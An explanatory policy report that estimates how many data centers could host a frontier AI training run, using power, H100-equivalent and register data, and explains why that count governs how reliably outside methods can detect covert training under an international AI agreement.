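# How Many Data Centers Could Train a Frontier AI Model, and What the Number Means for Detecting Covert Training

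## What is counted, and why detection depends on it

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Ordinary data centers store files, run websites and process payments. A growing number hold AI chips, which do the huge volumes of simple arithmetic that modern AI systems require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. *AI data centers*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organization that follows the industry, describes warehouses of these chips that use as much power as small cities. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years.

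Companies use AI chips mainly for training and inference. Training uses a vast body of data to adjust the billions of numbers that make up a model until it performs well, and a training run is one such effort from start to finish. Inference is running a finished model to answer its users. Most AI chips can do either job, so a site that could host a training run may never host one. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for large-scale AI development at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and puts frontier development in early 2025 closer to hundreds of thousands of chips.

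Covert training is a large training run that its operator hides from those entitled to know about it. Anyone who searches for it from outside will also flag data centers that are doing nothing wrong, and the number of such data centers largely determines how often a flag is correct.

### Why a state would search from outside

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and accept monitoring of it. Both could go on building more capable systems, and each would gain warning of what the other was doing. The agreement would be of little use unless each could check the other's compliance, since a state that keeps its word while its rival cheats may fall behind. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that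 any method of checking should be very likely to catch a violation, and should catch it before the violator gains a meaningful lead.

Inspectors can enter a data center only if its government lets them. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat separately national technical means, the arms-control term for methods a state can use without asking permission. These include satellite and infrared images, estimates of electricity use, customs records, financial intelligence and informants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise recommends satellite images as one tool among several for monitoring future AI agreements. An operator can counter these methods, such as by building underground or pumping waste heat into a large body of water. The searcher usually obtains a signal that marks a site as suspect, such as heat or power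 draw, rather than proof.

In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and because every inspection could also be used to spy. The two governments never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Had earthquakes been rare, a few inspections a year might have covered every suspicious tremor. Similarly, a few inspections might be enough to detect covert training if few innocent data centers could be mistaken for covert ones.

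### How often a flag is right

A candidate site is a facility with enough power and AI chips to host a training run of the size in question. Suppose K candidate sites are hosting covert training and N are innocent. The base rate is the covert share of all candidates, K / (K + N). A detection method's detection rate, s, is the share of covert sites it flags, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent sites it flags.

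On average the method will flag sK covert sites and fN innocent ones. Precision is the share of flagged sites that really are hosting covert training:

precision = sK / (sK + fN)

If one site is covert and 100 are innocent (K = 1, N = 100), a method that never misses (s = 1) but wrongly flags one innocent site in ten (f = 10%) will flag the covert site and, on average, ten innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged sites that are covert, is therefore about one in eleven. A 10% false alarm rate does not make a flag 90% reliable, because that rate is a share of the innocent sites, not of the flagged ones.

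Inspectors limited to the three visits a year that Moscow offered in 1963 would need more than three and a half years to check all eleven flags, or about a year and a half with the seven visits Washington wanted. A large training run lasts months, so it could end before they reached it.

The same relation is easier to reason about as odds. The odds that a flagged site is covert equal (s / f) × (K / N). In the example, the method multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 100 by ten, which gives 1 to 10. Because s is already at its maximum, only a lower false alarm rate or fewer innocent sites would improve these odds, and the number of innocent sites has little to do with the quality of the sensor.

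The number of capable data centers, N, matters so much partly because the number of covert sites, K, need not grow with it. A state that wants one secret model needs one site, whether the world has fifty capable data centers or five thousand. There is no particular reason to expect covert sites to multiply as fast as data centers, as they would have to for the base rate, and therefore precision, to hold steady. K is also the quantity that outsiders know least about. It may be zero, in which case every flag is false. A searcher who only suspects cheating can use the expected number of covert sites, which may be well below one, and precision drops accordingly.

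The formula simplifies by treating f as an average over all innocent sites, but some sites may be more likely than others to cause false alarms. An innocent site that resembles a covert one today will probably still resemble it next month, so a second look with the same instrument may add very little information, and a different kind of evidence is more useful.

In 1977 a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, proposed numerical targets for both rates, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the detection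 target in safeguards modeling at about 90% for significant diversions. An AI treaty could borrow such targets, but how far to trust a flag would also depend on K and N.

### A hidden facility or a hidden run

N depends on whether the searcher is looking for hidden facilities or hidden runs. A hidden facility is a data center whose existence or purpose nobody has declared, while a hidden run is an undeclared training run inside a known data center.

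In the search for a hidden facility, the innocent population consists of the large sites that nobody has identified, and cataloguing shrinks it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in an overhead image: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Once an analyst has matched such a site to an owner and a declared purpose, it drops out of the search, and a later flag is more likely to indicate a hidden facility. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that searchers cannot fully rule out a hidden facility even as large as 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, although concealing one that large would be difficult.

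A search for a hidden training run has to rule out every innocent site capable of one. Knowing a data center's address and owner does not rule it out, because the suspicion concerns what its chips are doing. Baker and colleagues warn of the large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used. Even the user can be hard to identify. Epoch AI's database names one for 71 of its 96 sites, and some of those names are speculative. Many of those users train large models openly, so signs of training would not by themselves distinguish a violator from a company following the rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a site could clear itself with its operator's cooperation, which an outside observer does not have. The operator would record what the chips did, let a verifier check the record, and show that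 too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited run.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated its nuclear safeguards on material at declared facilities until undeclared material and activities turned up at undeclared locations in some states. In 1993, according to its glossary of safeguards terms, it began a program to verify that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. Work on AI verification has considered both known and undeclared sites from the start. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized runs in known ones, and Baker and colleagues, who adapted their scheme from the IAEA's, make each a separate goal of verification. They also note that a declared data center may contain a cluster of chips that its operator left out of the declaration. Because the building is known, someone searching from outside faces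 the same difficulty as with any hidden run.

Baker and colleagues reason that a rational violator will take whichever of the two routes is less likely to be detected, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weaker half. A thorough catalogue of the world's data centers could therefore push a violator toward the hidden run, which the catalogue is less useful for detecting.

### One building, one campus or several

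A count also needs a rule for what makes one site, because a campus may contain several buildings and a building may contain several halls of computers. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, the buildings should be less than 10 km apart. They need not share a network, and a single building and a whole campus each count as one data center.

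OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how much the counting rule can change the total. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing equipment at 206 megawatts (MW) when two buildings were operating, and now estimates it at 824 MW, which is equivalent to eight buildings at the same power per building. Abilene adds one to the world total under the campus rule, but would add about eight if each building were counted separately.

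If the unit is too small, a real candidate may be left off the list because no single entry is large enough to host the run. A unit that is too large can mask a covert run in one building with the declared work in neighboring buildings. A campus is a sensible compromise for a search from outside, since its buildings often share a power supply and appear together in one satellite image.

A harder problem is that developers can join data centers on distant campuses for a single training run. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained Gemini Ultra this way. They imagine a state that needs 100,000 H100 chips and spreads them over 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Splitting the run lowers the size threshold, the power or computing capacity above which a site is counted, so the count includes many more innocent sites. But the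 violator would have to conceal and staff 20 sites, and the discovery of any one might lead to the rest.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty should mainly track AI chips, starting at the few factories able to make them, rather than rely on finding buildings. Chips are closer to what the rules would govern, and most data centers contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still have states watch data center construction. A government with no access to factories or sales records has to rely on observing buildings and their power supplies.

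### Measuring size: IT power and H100-equivalents

IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, networking and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overhead. The ratio of total facility power capacity to IT power capacity is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (large cloud and internet companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Abilene's 206 megawatts (MW) of IT power corresponded to 288 MW for the whole facility. For the 96 sites in the database combined, Epoch AI gives 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of total facility power.

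Mixing figures for total capacity and computer capacity changes the count. A facility with a total capacity of 100 MW and a ratio of 1.4 has only about 71 MW for its computers, so it meets a 100 MW threshold for total capacity but not for computer capacity. Data centers also typically use only 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so an observer who mistakes measured power draw for capacity will underestimate a site's size.

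Power is an imperfect guide to computing, since newer chips do more work per watt. Hence the second measure, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a site's computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit speed. (Eight-bit numbers are a compact format that most frontier training runs now use.) Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the speed of one H100:

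H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The result is a unit of capacity that doesn't identify which chips are in the building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* rates that Nebraska site at 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power, though the site runs on Google's own TPUs. The same page projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is four and a half times the computing capacity for about 1.7 times the power.

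Rankings also depend on the measure. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, leads the Epoch AI list in IT power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2 in Memphis, but Colossus 2 has 1,112,000 H100e to New Carlisle's 818,000. The H100e figure is usually less certain than the power figure. Where nobody has disclosed the hardware, Epoch AI infers the chip type from the owner and date, and the quantity from the IT power, so an error in the power estimate carries over into the computing estimate. And peak speed is a data-sheet maximum that no real training run sustains.

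## Training requirements: the power and chips a candidate site needs

A site's H100e figure becomes useful when compared with the amount of computing a training run needs. Developers measure a run by its total number of arithmetic operations. That total and the length of the run determine how many chips a candidate site needs, and the type of chip determines how much power they draw.

### From operations to chips

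Training a language model takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 288 billion active parameters and over 30 trillion tokens of training data. Training it therefore takes 6 × (2.88 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models.

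The number of chips then follows from a short formula:

chips needed = training operations / (duration × peak speed × utilization)

Duration is in seconds, peak speed is in operations per second per chip, and utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). In a 90-day run at 35% of its 8-bit peak, each H100 contributes (7.776 × 10⁶) × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35, or about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 19,000 H100e, and one of 10²⁷ needs about 186,000. These results, and the power figures that follow from them, are original calculations from published inputs.

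Utilization is the least certain input. Using the 30% that Epoch AI assumes in its study of decentralized training, instead of 35%, would raise the second figure to about 217,000. The 35% also has to account for time lost to breakdowns, though a well-run system loses little. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that training of Google's Gemini 2.5 achieved 93% of the progress it would have made without failures and recovery. Number format matters more, because an H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so a developer who trained in 16-bit could need up to twice as many chips.

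### From chips to power

The same training run can need much more power at one site than at another. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,475,000 H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 0.84 kW per H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e and 170 MW, or about 2.1 kW per H100e, at a campus in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore need about 160 MW of IT power on hardware like Memphis's, and 390 MW on hardware like Huawei's. Horinger has fewer than half the chips required to finish in 90 days, so the run would take almost seven months there, even with every chip in use.

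The same division for other large sites, again using Epoch AI's estimates, puts most Nvidia sites close together and the rest higher:

| Site | Chips | H100e | IT power | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Nvidia | 769,000 | 636 MW | 0.83 kW |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 0.84 kW |
| Meta Prometheus | Nvidia | 770,000 | 676 MW | 0.88 kW |
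| Google Omaha | Google TPU | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.3 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |

Epoch AI often infers computing capacity from power, so these ratios partly reflect its own assumption rather than independent evidence. The ratio for Colossus 2 has some outside support from a securities filing, cited by Epoch AI, that lists at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips with over 400 MW, or roughly 1.8 kW per chip. Each GB300 does the work of more than two H100s.

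Power per H100e has fallen quickly with newer chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, the older neighbor of Colossus 2, had 200,000 H100-class chips and required about 300 MW in March 2025. That is 1.5 kW per H100e, almost twice the figure for Colossus 2. The paper also found that performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year across the leading systems from 2019 to 2025. For OpenAI's whole fleet, the company's reported power and Epoch AI's estimates of its computing capacity imply a fall from about 1.9 kW per H100e at the end of 2023 to about 1.1 kW at the end of 2025.

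Performance per watt can rise much more in a single generation. According to figures from Jouppi and colleagues, Google's 2025 training chip, Ironwood, delivers more than five times the performance per watt of its 2023 predecessor, partly because it added fast 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's next generation may deliver less performance per watt than its current one. Epoch AI projects that a new building at Horinger, which will use Ascend 950 chips, will add 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. That projection rests on a reported number of chips and an assumed occupancy rate, so it could easily change.

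Two sites that meet the same megawatt threshold can therefore differ widely in computing capacity. At these ratios, 100 MW of IT power supports about 118,000 H100e in Memphis but only 48,000 at Horinger. A lower threshold, based on the most efficient chips, will include many sites that are too weak to host the run, while a higher one, based on the least efficient chips, would exclude sites that could host it. The higher threshold is defensible where export controls or domestic supply limit an operator to inefficient chips, provided that the site has no smuggled Nvidia chips.

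### The largest runs and the legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. These laws count operations regardless of how long the run takes or where it happens, so estimating the size of data center needed to reach a threshold requires assuming a duration.

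Neither threshold marks the frontier any longer. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ operations. It believed another 22 were below that threshold but could not rule them out. The first model it placed above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Based on past trends, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

The best estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 are 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok-3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Epoch AI considers the Grok-3 figure fairly precise but calls its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative. When a developer discloses too little to calculate the operations directly, Epoch AI often infers them from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose training computation it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.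 An error of that size changes the estimated number of chips needed by the same factor.

The Grok figures are at least physically plausible. At 35% utilization, the 200,000 chips in Colossus could have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, roughly twice what training Grok 4 required.

The size of a frontier training run in 2026 is harder to estimate because the leading companies have stopped publishing the figures needed. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026. It also estimates that the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of that growth after Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. However, models have not always kept up with past growth. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of initial training in 2025 to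 match the growth between earlier GPT models, and OpenAI did not train it on that scale. For a frontier run in 2026, 10²⁷ operations is a reasonable working estimate, although the largest undisclosed runs could be a few times bigger.

| Run | Operations | H100e for 90 days | IT power at Colossus 2's ratio | IT power at Horinger's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 1,900 | 1.6 MW | 3.9 MW |
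| California and New York threshold | 10²⁶ | 19,000 | 16 MW | 39 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 93,000 | 78 MW | 195 MW |
| Working size for 2026 | 10²⁷ | 186,000 | 160 MW | 390 MW |
| Grok 4 plus one year of trend growth | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 464,000 | 390 MW | 970 MW |

With Epoch AI's default ratios, cooling and other overhead would raise the 160 MW to between 190 and 220 MW for the whole facility. Training at the EU threshold, at the bottom of the table, needs so little power that searching for large, hot buildings would be nearly useless for enforcing it.

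The table gives the smallest site that could host each run alone. A larger site would need to use only part of its capacity. Colossus 2 could complete 10²⁷ operations in about 11 days, or in 90 days with one-eighth of its chips. The other seven-eighths could continue declared work, which would make a hidden run harder to find. The share of the largest site needed for a run of fixed size is also shrinking, since the record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

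### Longer runs and better algorithms

Tripling the length of a run cuts the chips and power it needs to a third. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need 62,000 H100e and about 52 MW over nine months instead of 90 days, on hardware like that at Colossus 2. It would need 31,000 H100e and 26 MW over 18 months.

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake one still finishing an older run. Its 90% confidence interval for the longest worthwhile run is 6 to 14 months.

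That limit comes from commercial competition. A covert operator may care more about staying small than about finishing first, so it might accept an 18-month run that no company would choose. The longer run would give informants and inspectors more time to expose the operator, and the model might be out of date by the time it is ready.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that this number falls about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. If the energy efficiency of chips also keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, the power needed to match a given model falls about fourfold annually. Matching a model that takes 160 MW to train today would then take about 40 MW in a year and 10 MW in two.

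The right size threshold therefore depends on what an agreement prohibits. If it prohibits runs above a fixed number of operations, the power needed to break it falls only as fast as chips improve. If the concern is a fixed level of capability, the threshold has to fall much faster, and the count will include more and more ordinary data centers. But a state that wants a secret model as good as the best public one will probably need a larger site each year, because frontier training computation has grown faster than chips have improved.

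### Training across several campuses

All of these thresholds assume that the chips are in one place. The simplest way to split a run across sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model. Training proceeds in steps. At each step, every site processes part of a batch of data, in proportion to its computing capacity, and calculates how to adjust every parameter. The sites then exchange and combine these proposed adjustments, known as gradients, and each site applies the same combined update to its copy.

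The exchange happens at every step, so a slow connection would leave the chips idle. Epoch AI worked through an extreme case, a 10 GW run split across 23 hypothetical sites beside gas power plants in the eastern United States. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the run would make about 1.8 million updates in 100 days, or about one every five seconds. A signal would take about 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber. With links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, a full exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would last at most 5% longer. Epoch AI priced the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

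Initial training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is the hardest part to split across sites. Epoch AI notes that much of a real run would go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the results. Sites can do much of this work separately and exchange far less data than in initial training.

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the multi-site run that Scher and Thiergart cite, using data parallelism between large groups of TPUs, according to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several groups of 8,960 chips each. The 93% figure from Jouppi and colleagues is for the Gemini 2.5 run. But a run that uses several data centers may still be on one campus. Epoch AI describes the Gemini 2.5 buildings as nearby, so they might count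 as one site under its 10 km rule of thumb.

*Multicluster training*, a collection of notes on the technique, reports that OpenAI has also confirmed using several clusters to train GPT-4.5. The notes quote an OpenAI paper on power stabilization that mentions training jobs occupying multiple data centers on the same electrical grid. This again doesn't establish how far apart the data centers are.

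Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the clearest case of a long-distance system, a direct connection between the company's Fairwater data centers in those two places, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) presents the network mainly as a way to allocate varied work among sites and keep the chips busy. None of these accounts names a frontier model that Microsoft or a customer trained across both sites. They are good evidence that a company has built the means to split a training run over hundreds of miles, but weaker evidence that anyone has yet trained a frontier model that way.

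Operators often spread AI work across sites because of limits on electricity. Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks*, explain that data is far easier to move than power, so Google distributes AI work across campuses to avoid being constrained by the power limit of any one campus. A covert operator also has a reason to spread out the work, since a lower power draw at each site is harder to notice.

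Very fast private links are a possible weakness for such an operator, because somebody has to lay the fiber and supply the switches, but that weakness may not last. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method that divides a training run among "islands" of chips, which work for longer periods by themselves and exchange updates without making each other wait. Google DeepMind used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can provide. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1%, against 64.4% with conventional training. The method can also mix chip generations, which would suit an operator that has to gather hardware piecemeal. Frontier models are far larger than 12 billion parameters, and these results do not establish that the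 method works as well at that size.

Legitimate companies still have reasons to prefer one large campus. Splitting a training run across sites adds network links that can fail, makes the software more complicated, and requires permits and skilled workers at each location. Epoch AI expects companies to split runs mainly when no single site can supply enough power, and even then to use sites of hundreds of megawatts or more. Any sensible count of candidate sites would still include sites that large.

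The count is much less useful for detecting an operator who splits a run to hide it, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 small sites. Ten 16 MW sites could together host the 160 MW run, and a tracker would have to lower its threshold from 160 MW to 16 MW to catch them.

Another option is to count each group of linked campuses as one site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that treats Google's campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs as a single AI supercomputer. This works when a company's network is public knowledge. Linked campuses are much harder to identify from overhead, since long-distance fiber typically runs underground beside highways, and two campuses with the same owner may not share a training run. A count of single sites above 160 MW best represents how many places could host the run alone. More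 sites could take part in a shared run, and no power threshold determines how many.

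## Industry inventories and public registers

One way to estimate how many sites could host a training run of 10²⁷ operations is to take a list of the world's data centers and remove every site with less than 160 MW of IT power. Companies and governments keep several such lists, but most of the published versions give neither each site's power nor its chips. The broadest lists contain thousands of facilities, nearly all of them much too small, while the narrower ones mostly select sites by operator.

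### Directories that list almost everything

Data Center Map is a global online directory of data centers, from hyperscale sites to small edge facilities close to their users. Participation is voluntary, and operators submit and update most of the entries themselves, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). A company that rents out space has much more to gain from advertising in a directory than one that builds only for itself.

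PeeringDB is a user-maintained registry that mainly shows where internet networks can connect to one another. Mitchell's *Measuring Data Center Growth* counts 1,380 data centers in it for the United States, 348 for Brazil, 330 for Germany, 248 for the United Kingdom, 245 for India and two for Antarctica. Buildings are included because networks connect there, regardless of size. The US total grew by only 34 in the year from July 2025, during a construction boom, which suggests that new AI campuses seldom register.

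The directories' counts also differ. For Germany, PeeringDB lists 330 sites, the Commission's own estimate is 456, and Cloudscene, another directory cited in the Commission's study, lists 529. These differences hardly matter for counting candidate sites, because few of the disputed facilities are likely to be large.

The Commission's study indicates how small most data centers are. It estimated that the EU has 2,199 data centers, using Data Center Map as its main source. It also had data on 770 sites from the EU's mandatory reporting scheme, about 700 of which disclosed their IT power. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation of how long a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take at the top of each size range, if the whole site held chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 and did nothing else.

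| Installed IT power | Reporting EU sites | Share of sites that gave a size | Time for a run of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 14% | 79 years |
| 500 kW–1 MW | 140 | 20% | 39 years |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 27% | 20 years |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 31% | 4 years |
| Over 10 MW | 55 | 8% | Depends on the site |

The median site had about 1.3 MW, less than a hundredth of the 160 MW needed to finish training in 90 days. The share of large sites is probably higher in the United States, where most hyperscale capacity is, but the number of sites in a directory is still a poor starting point for estimating N, the number of innocent candidate sites.

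### The European register

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires the operator of any data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report to a European database every year. Operators report the site's name, owner, location, opening date, floor area, IT power, energy and water use, and server capacity. The European Commission has data centers that share a facility report separately, so the database can contain more entries than buildings.

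The directive's size cut-off is low enough to include every data center that could host a frontier run on its own, which makes it nearly ideal on paper for finding covert training. But the directive exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense and civil protection from its duty to publish information, and a state's secret project might well be in one of those.

Compliance has been weak too. The 770 sites that reported in the first round, which covered 2023, were 35% of an estimated total of 2,199. That share is uncertain because the total includes an unknown number of sites below 500 kW that did not have to report. Germany's reporting rate was 73%, Ireland's 15% and Sweden's 7%. Six member states contributed no usable data, and no national government could supply a complete count of the data centers on its territory.

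Ireland's low reporting rate is a particular problem because Dublin is the only European market among the world's twenty largest for hyperscale data centers, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026). Only 18 of an estimated 123 Irish data centers reported, and four of the 18 were above 10 MW. Extrapolating from the sites that reported would raise the EU's count of data centers above 10 MW from 55 to about 170, but there is no good reason to assume that the missing sites resemble them. A few unreported large sites would affect a count of candidates far more than hundreds of unreported small ones.

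Some of the reported figures also look wrong. Average installed IT power was 17 MW, thirteen times the median, but average IT energy use was 15.5 million kWh a year, equivalent to a constant draw of 1.8 MW. These averages would mean that European data centers run at about a tenth of their capacity, far below the usual 60–80%. More likely, a few operators entered their power in the wrong unit. According to the European Commission study, outliers and possible misreadings of units distort some of its averages. Multiplying 17 MW by the number of sites would greatly overestimate Europe's capacity.

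Of the data in the register, server capacity comes closest to recording AI chips. Uptime Institute (2025), an industry advisory organization, noted that operators use different metrics for ordinary servers and GPU servers, and recommended that they state which one they use. It also found that the duty to collect these figures from tenants had proved unworkable for colocation operators, which rent space and power to customers who bring their own computers. More than half of the reporting sites are colocation data centers, whose operators often don't know exactly what machines their tenants have or what those machines are doing.

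Very little of this is public in a form that would help someone look for covert training. The European Commission's online dashboard shows only aggregated data and does not list individual sites. Even the consultants who wrote the Commission's 2025 study received anonymized records that located each site only by country. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round of reporting, and that the Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state.

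In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centers above 500 kW, with the first labels due in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The labels would cover each site's energy use, water use and relationship with the power grid. They could help an analyst match a building in a satellite image to a declared data center, but they would not identify the chips inside.

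Aggregated statistics can't clear any particular site of suspicion, but a government that reported through such a scheme could give treaty inspectors access to its confidential records, which could clear many sites. The register would be much less useful for finding a hidden facility, since an operator willing to break a treaty would presumably also leave the facility out of its reports.

### American surveys

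The United States is still working toward a comparable register. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, launched three voluntary pilot surveys, covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. The agency identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and planned to ask each company about the energy use of at least one of its sites, so a company with twenty sites could participate fully by describing only one (EIA, 2026).

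The EIA's pilot surveys set no minimum size high enough to single out candidate sites. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency described a broad definition of a data center that includes parts of buildings as well as dedicated buildings. The questionnaire covers site characteristics, servers and electricity. But responses are voluntary and cover only selected sites in three regions, so they are useful mainly for designing a better survey and can't support a national count.

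The EIA told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley that it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were to end by September 30, 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In 2024 the agency used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency mines, but the survey stopped after two mining companies sued and called it rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. Even if an energy survey reaches every data center in the country, its users may still have to guess about AI computing unless it asks about chips.

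Japan and China also impose efficiency targets and reporting obligations on data centers, according to *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a report by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for border control and justice. Like Europe's rules, these are mainly about saving energy.

### Hyperscale data centers

Market research firms start their counts from the operators instead. Synergy Research Group tracks the large data centers of major cloud and internet companies. It counted 1,136 in operation at the end of 2024, across 19 companies (*Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136; Average Size Increases*, 2025). The total was 1,297 by the third quarter of 2025 (*Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, 2025) and 1,360 at the end of that year, the latest count (*Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, 2026).

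That is an increase of 224 in a year, well above the 130 to 140 that Synergy had forecast. Some of the increase may come from wider coverage, because Synergy was following 21 companies by August 2026, including the AI cloud firm CoreWeave. At the 2025 pace, the total would approach 1,600 by the end of 2026. Synergy knows of another 915 sites that companies are planning, building or fitting out.

Synergy counts both owned and leased facilities. It leaves out smaller points of presence, where a cloud company keeps some equipment near its customers, and discounts marketing claims about capacity that does not yet exist. It does not publish a minimum size in megawatts or a list of sites with its public totals, although its paid product includes a full inventory.

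The term "hyperscale" describes the operator and the general scale of its facilities, not the chips inside them. The companies in the count provide cloud computing, business software, search engines, social networks, online shops and games, and a building full of ordinary servers for any of these services qualifies. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Market Tracker* sorts the inventory by operator, region, country, city and ownership, none of which indicates whether a site has AI chips.

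The age of the sites suggests that many have few AI chips. Synergy's count of hyperscale data centers doubled in the five years to the end of 2024, so about 570 were running at the end of 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. Unless many of them have closed, they make up about two-fifths of the latest total. Operators can put AI chips into older buildings, but buildings designed for ordinary servers often lack the power and cooling for dense racks of GPUs.

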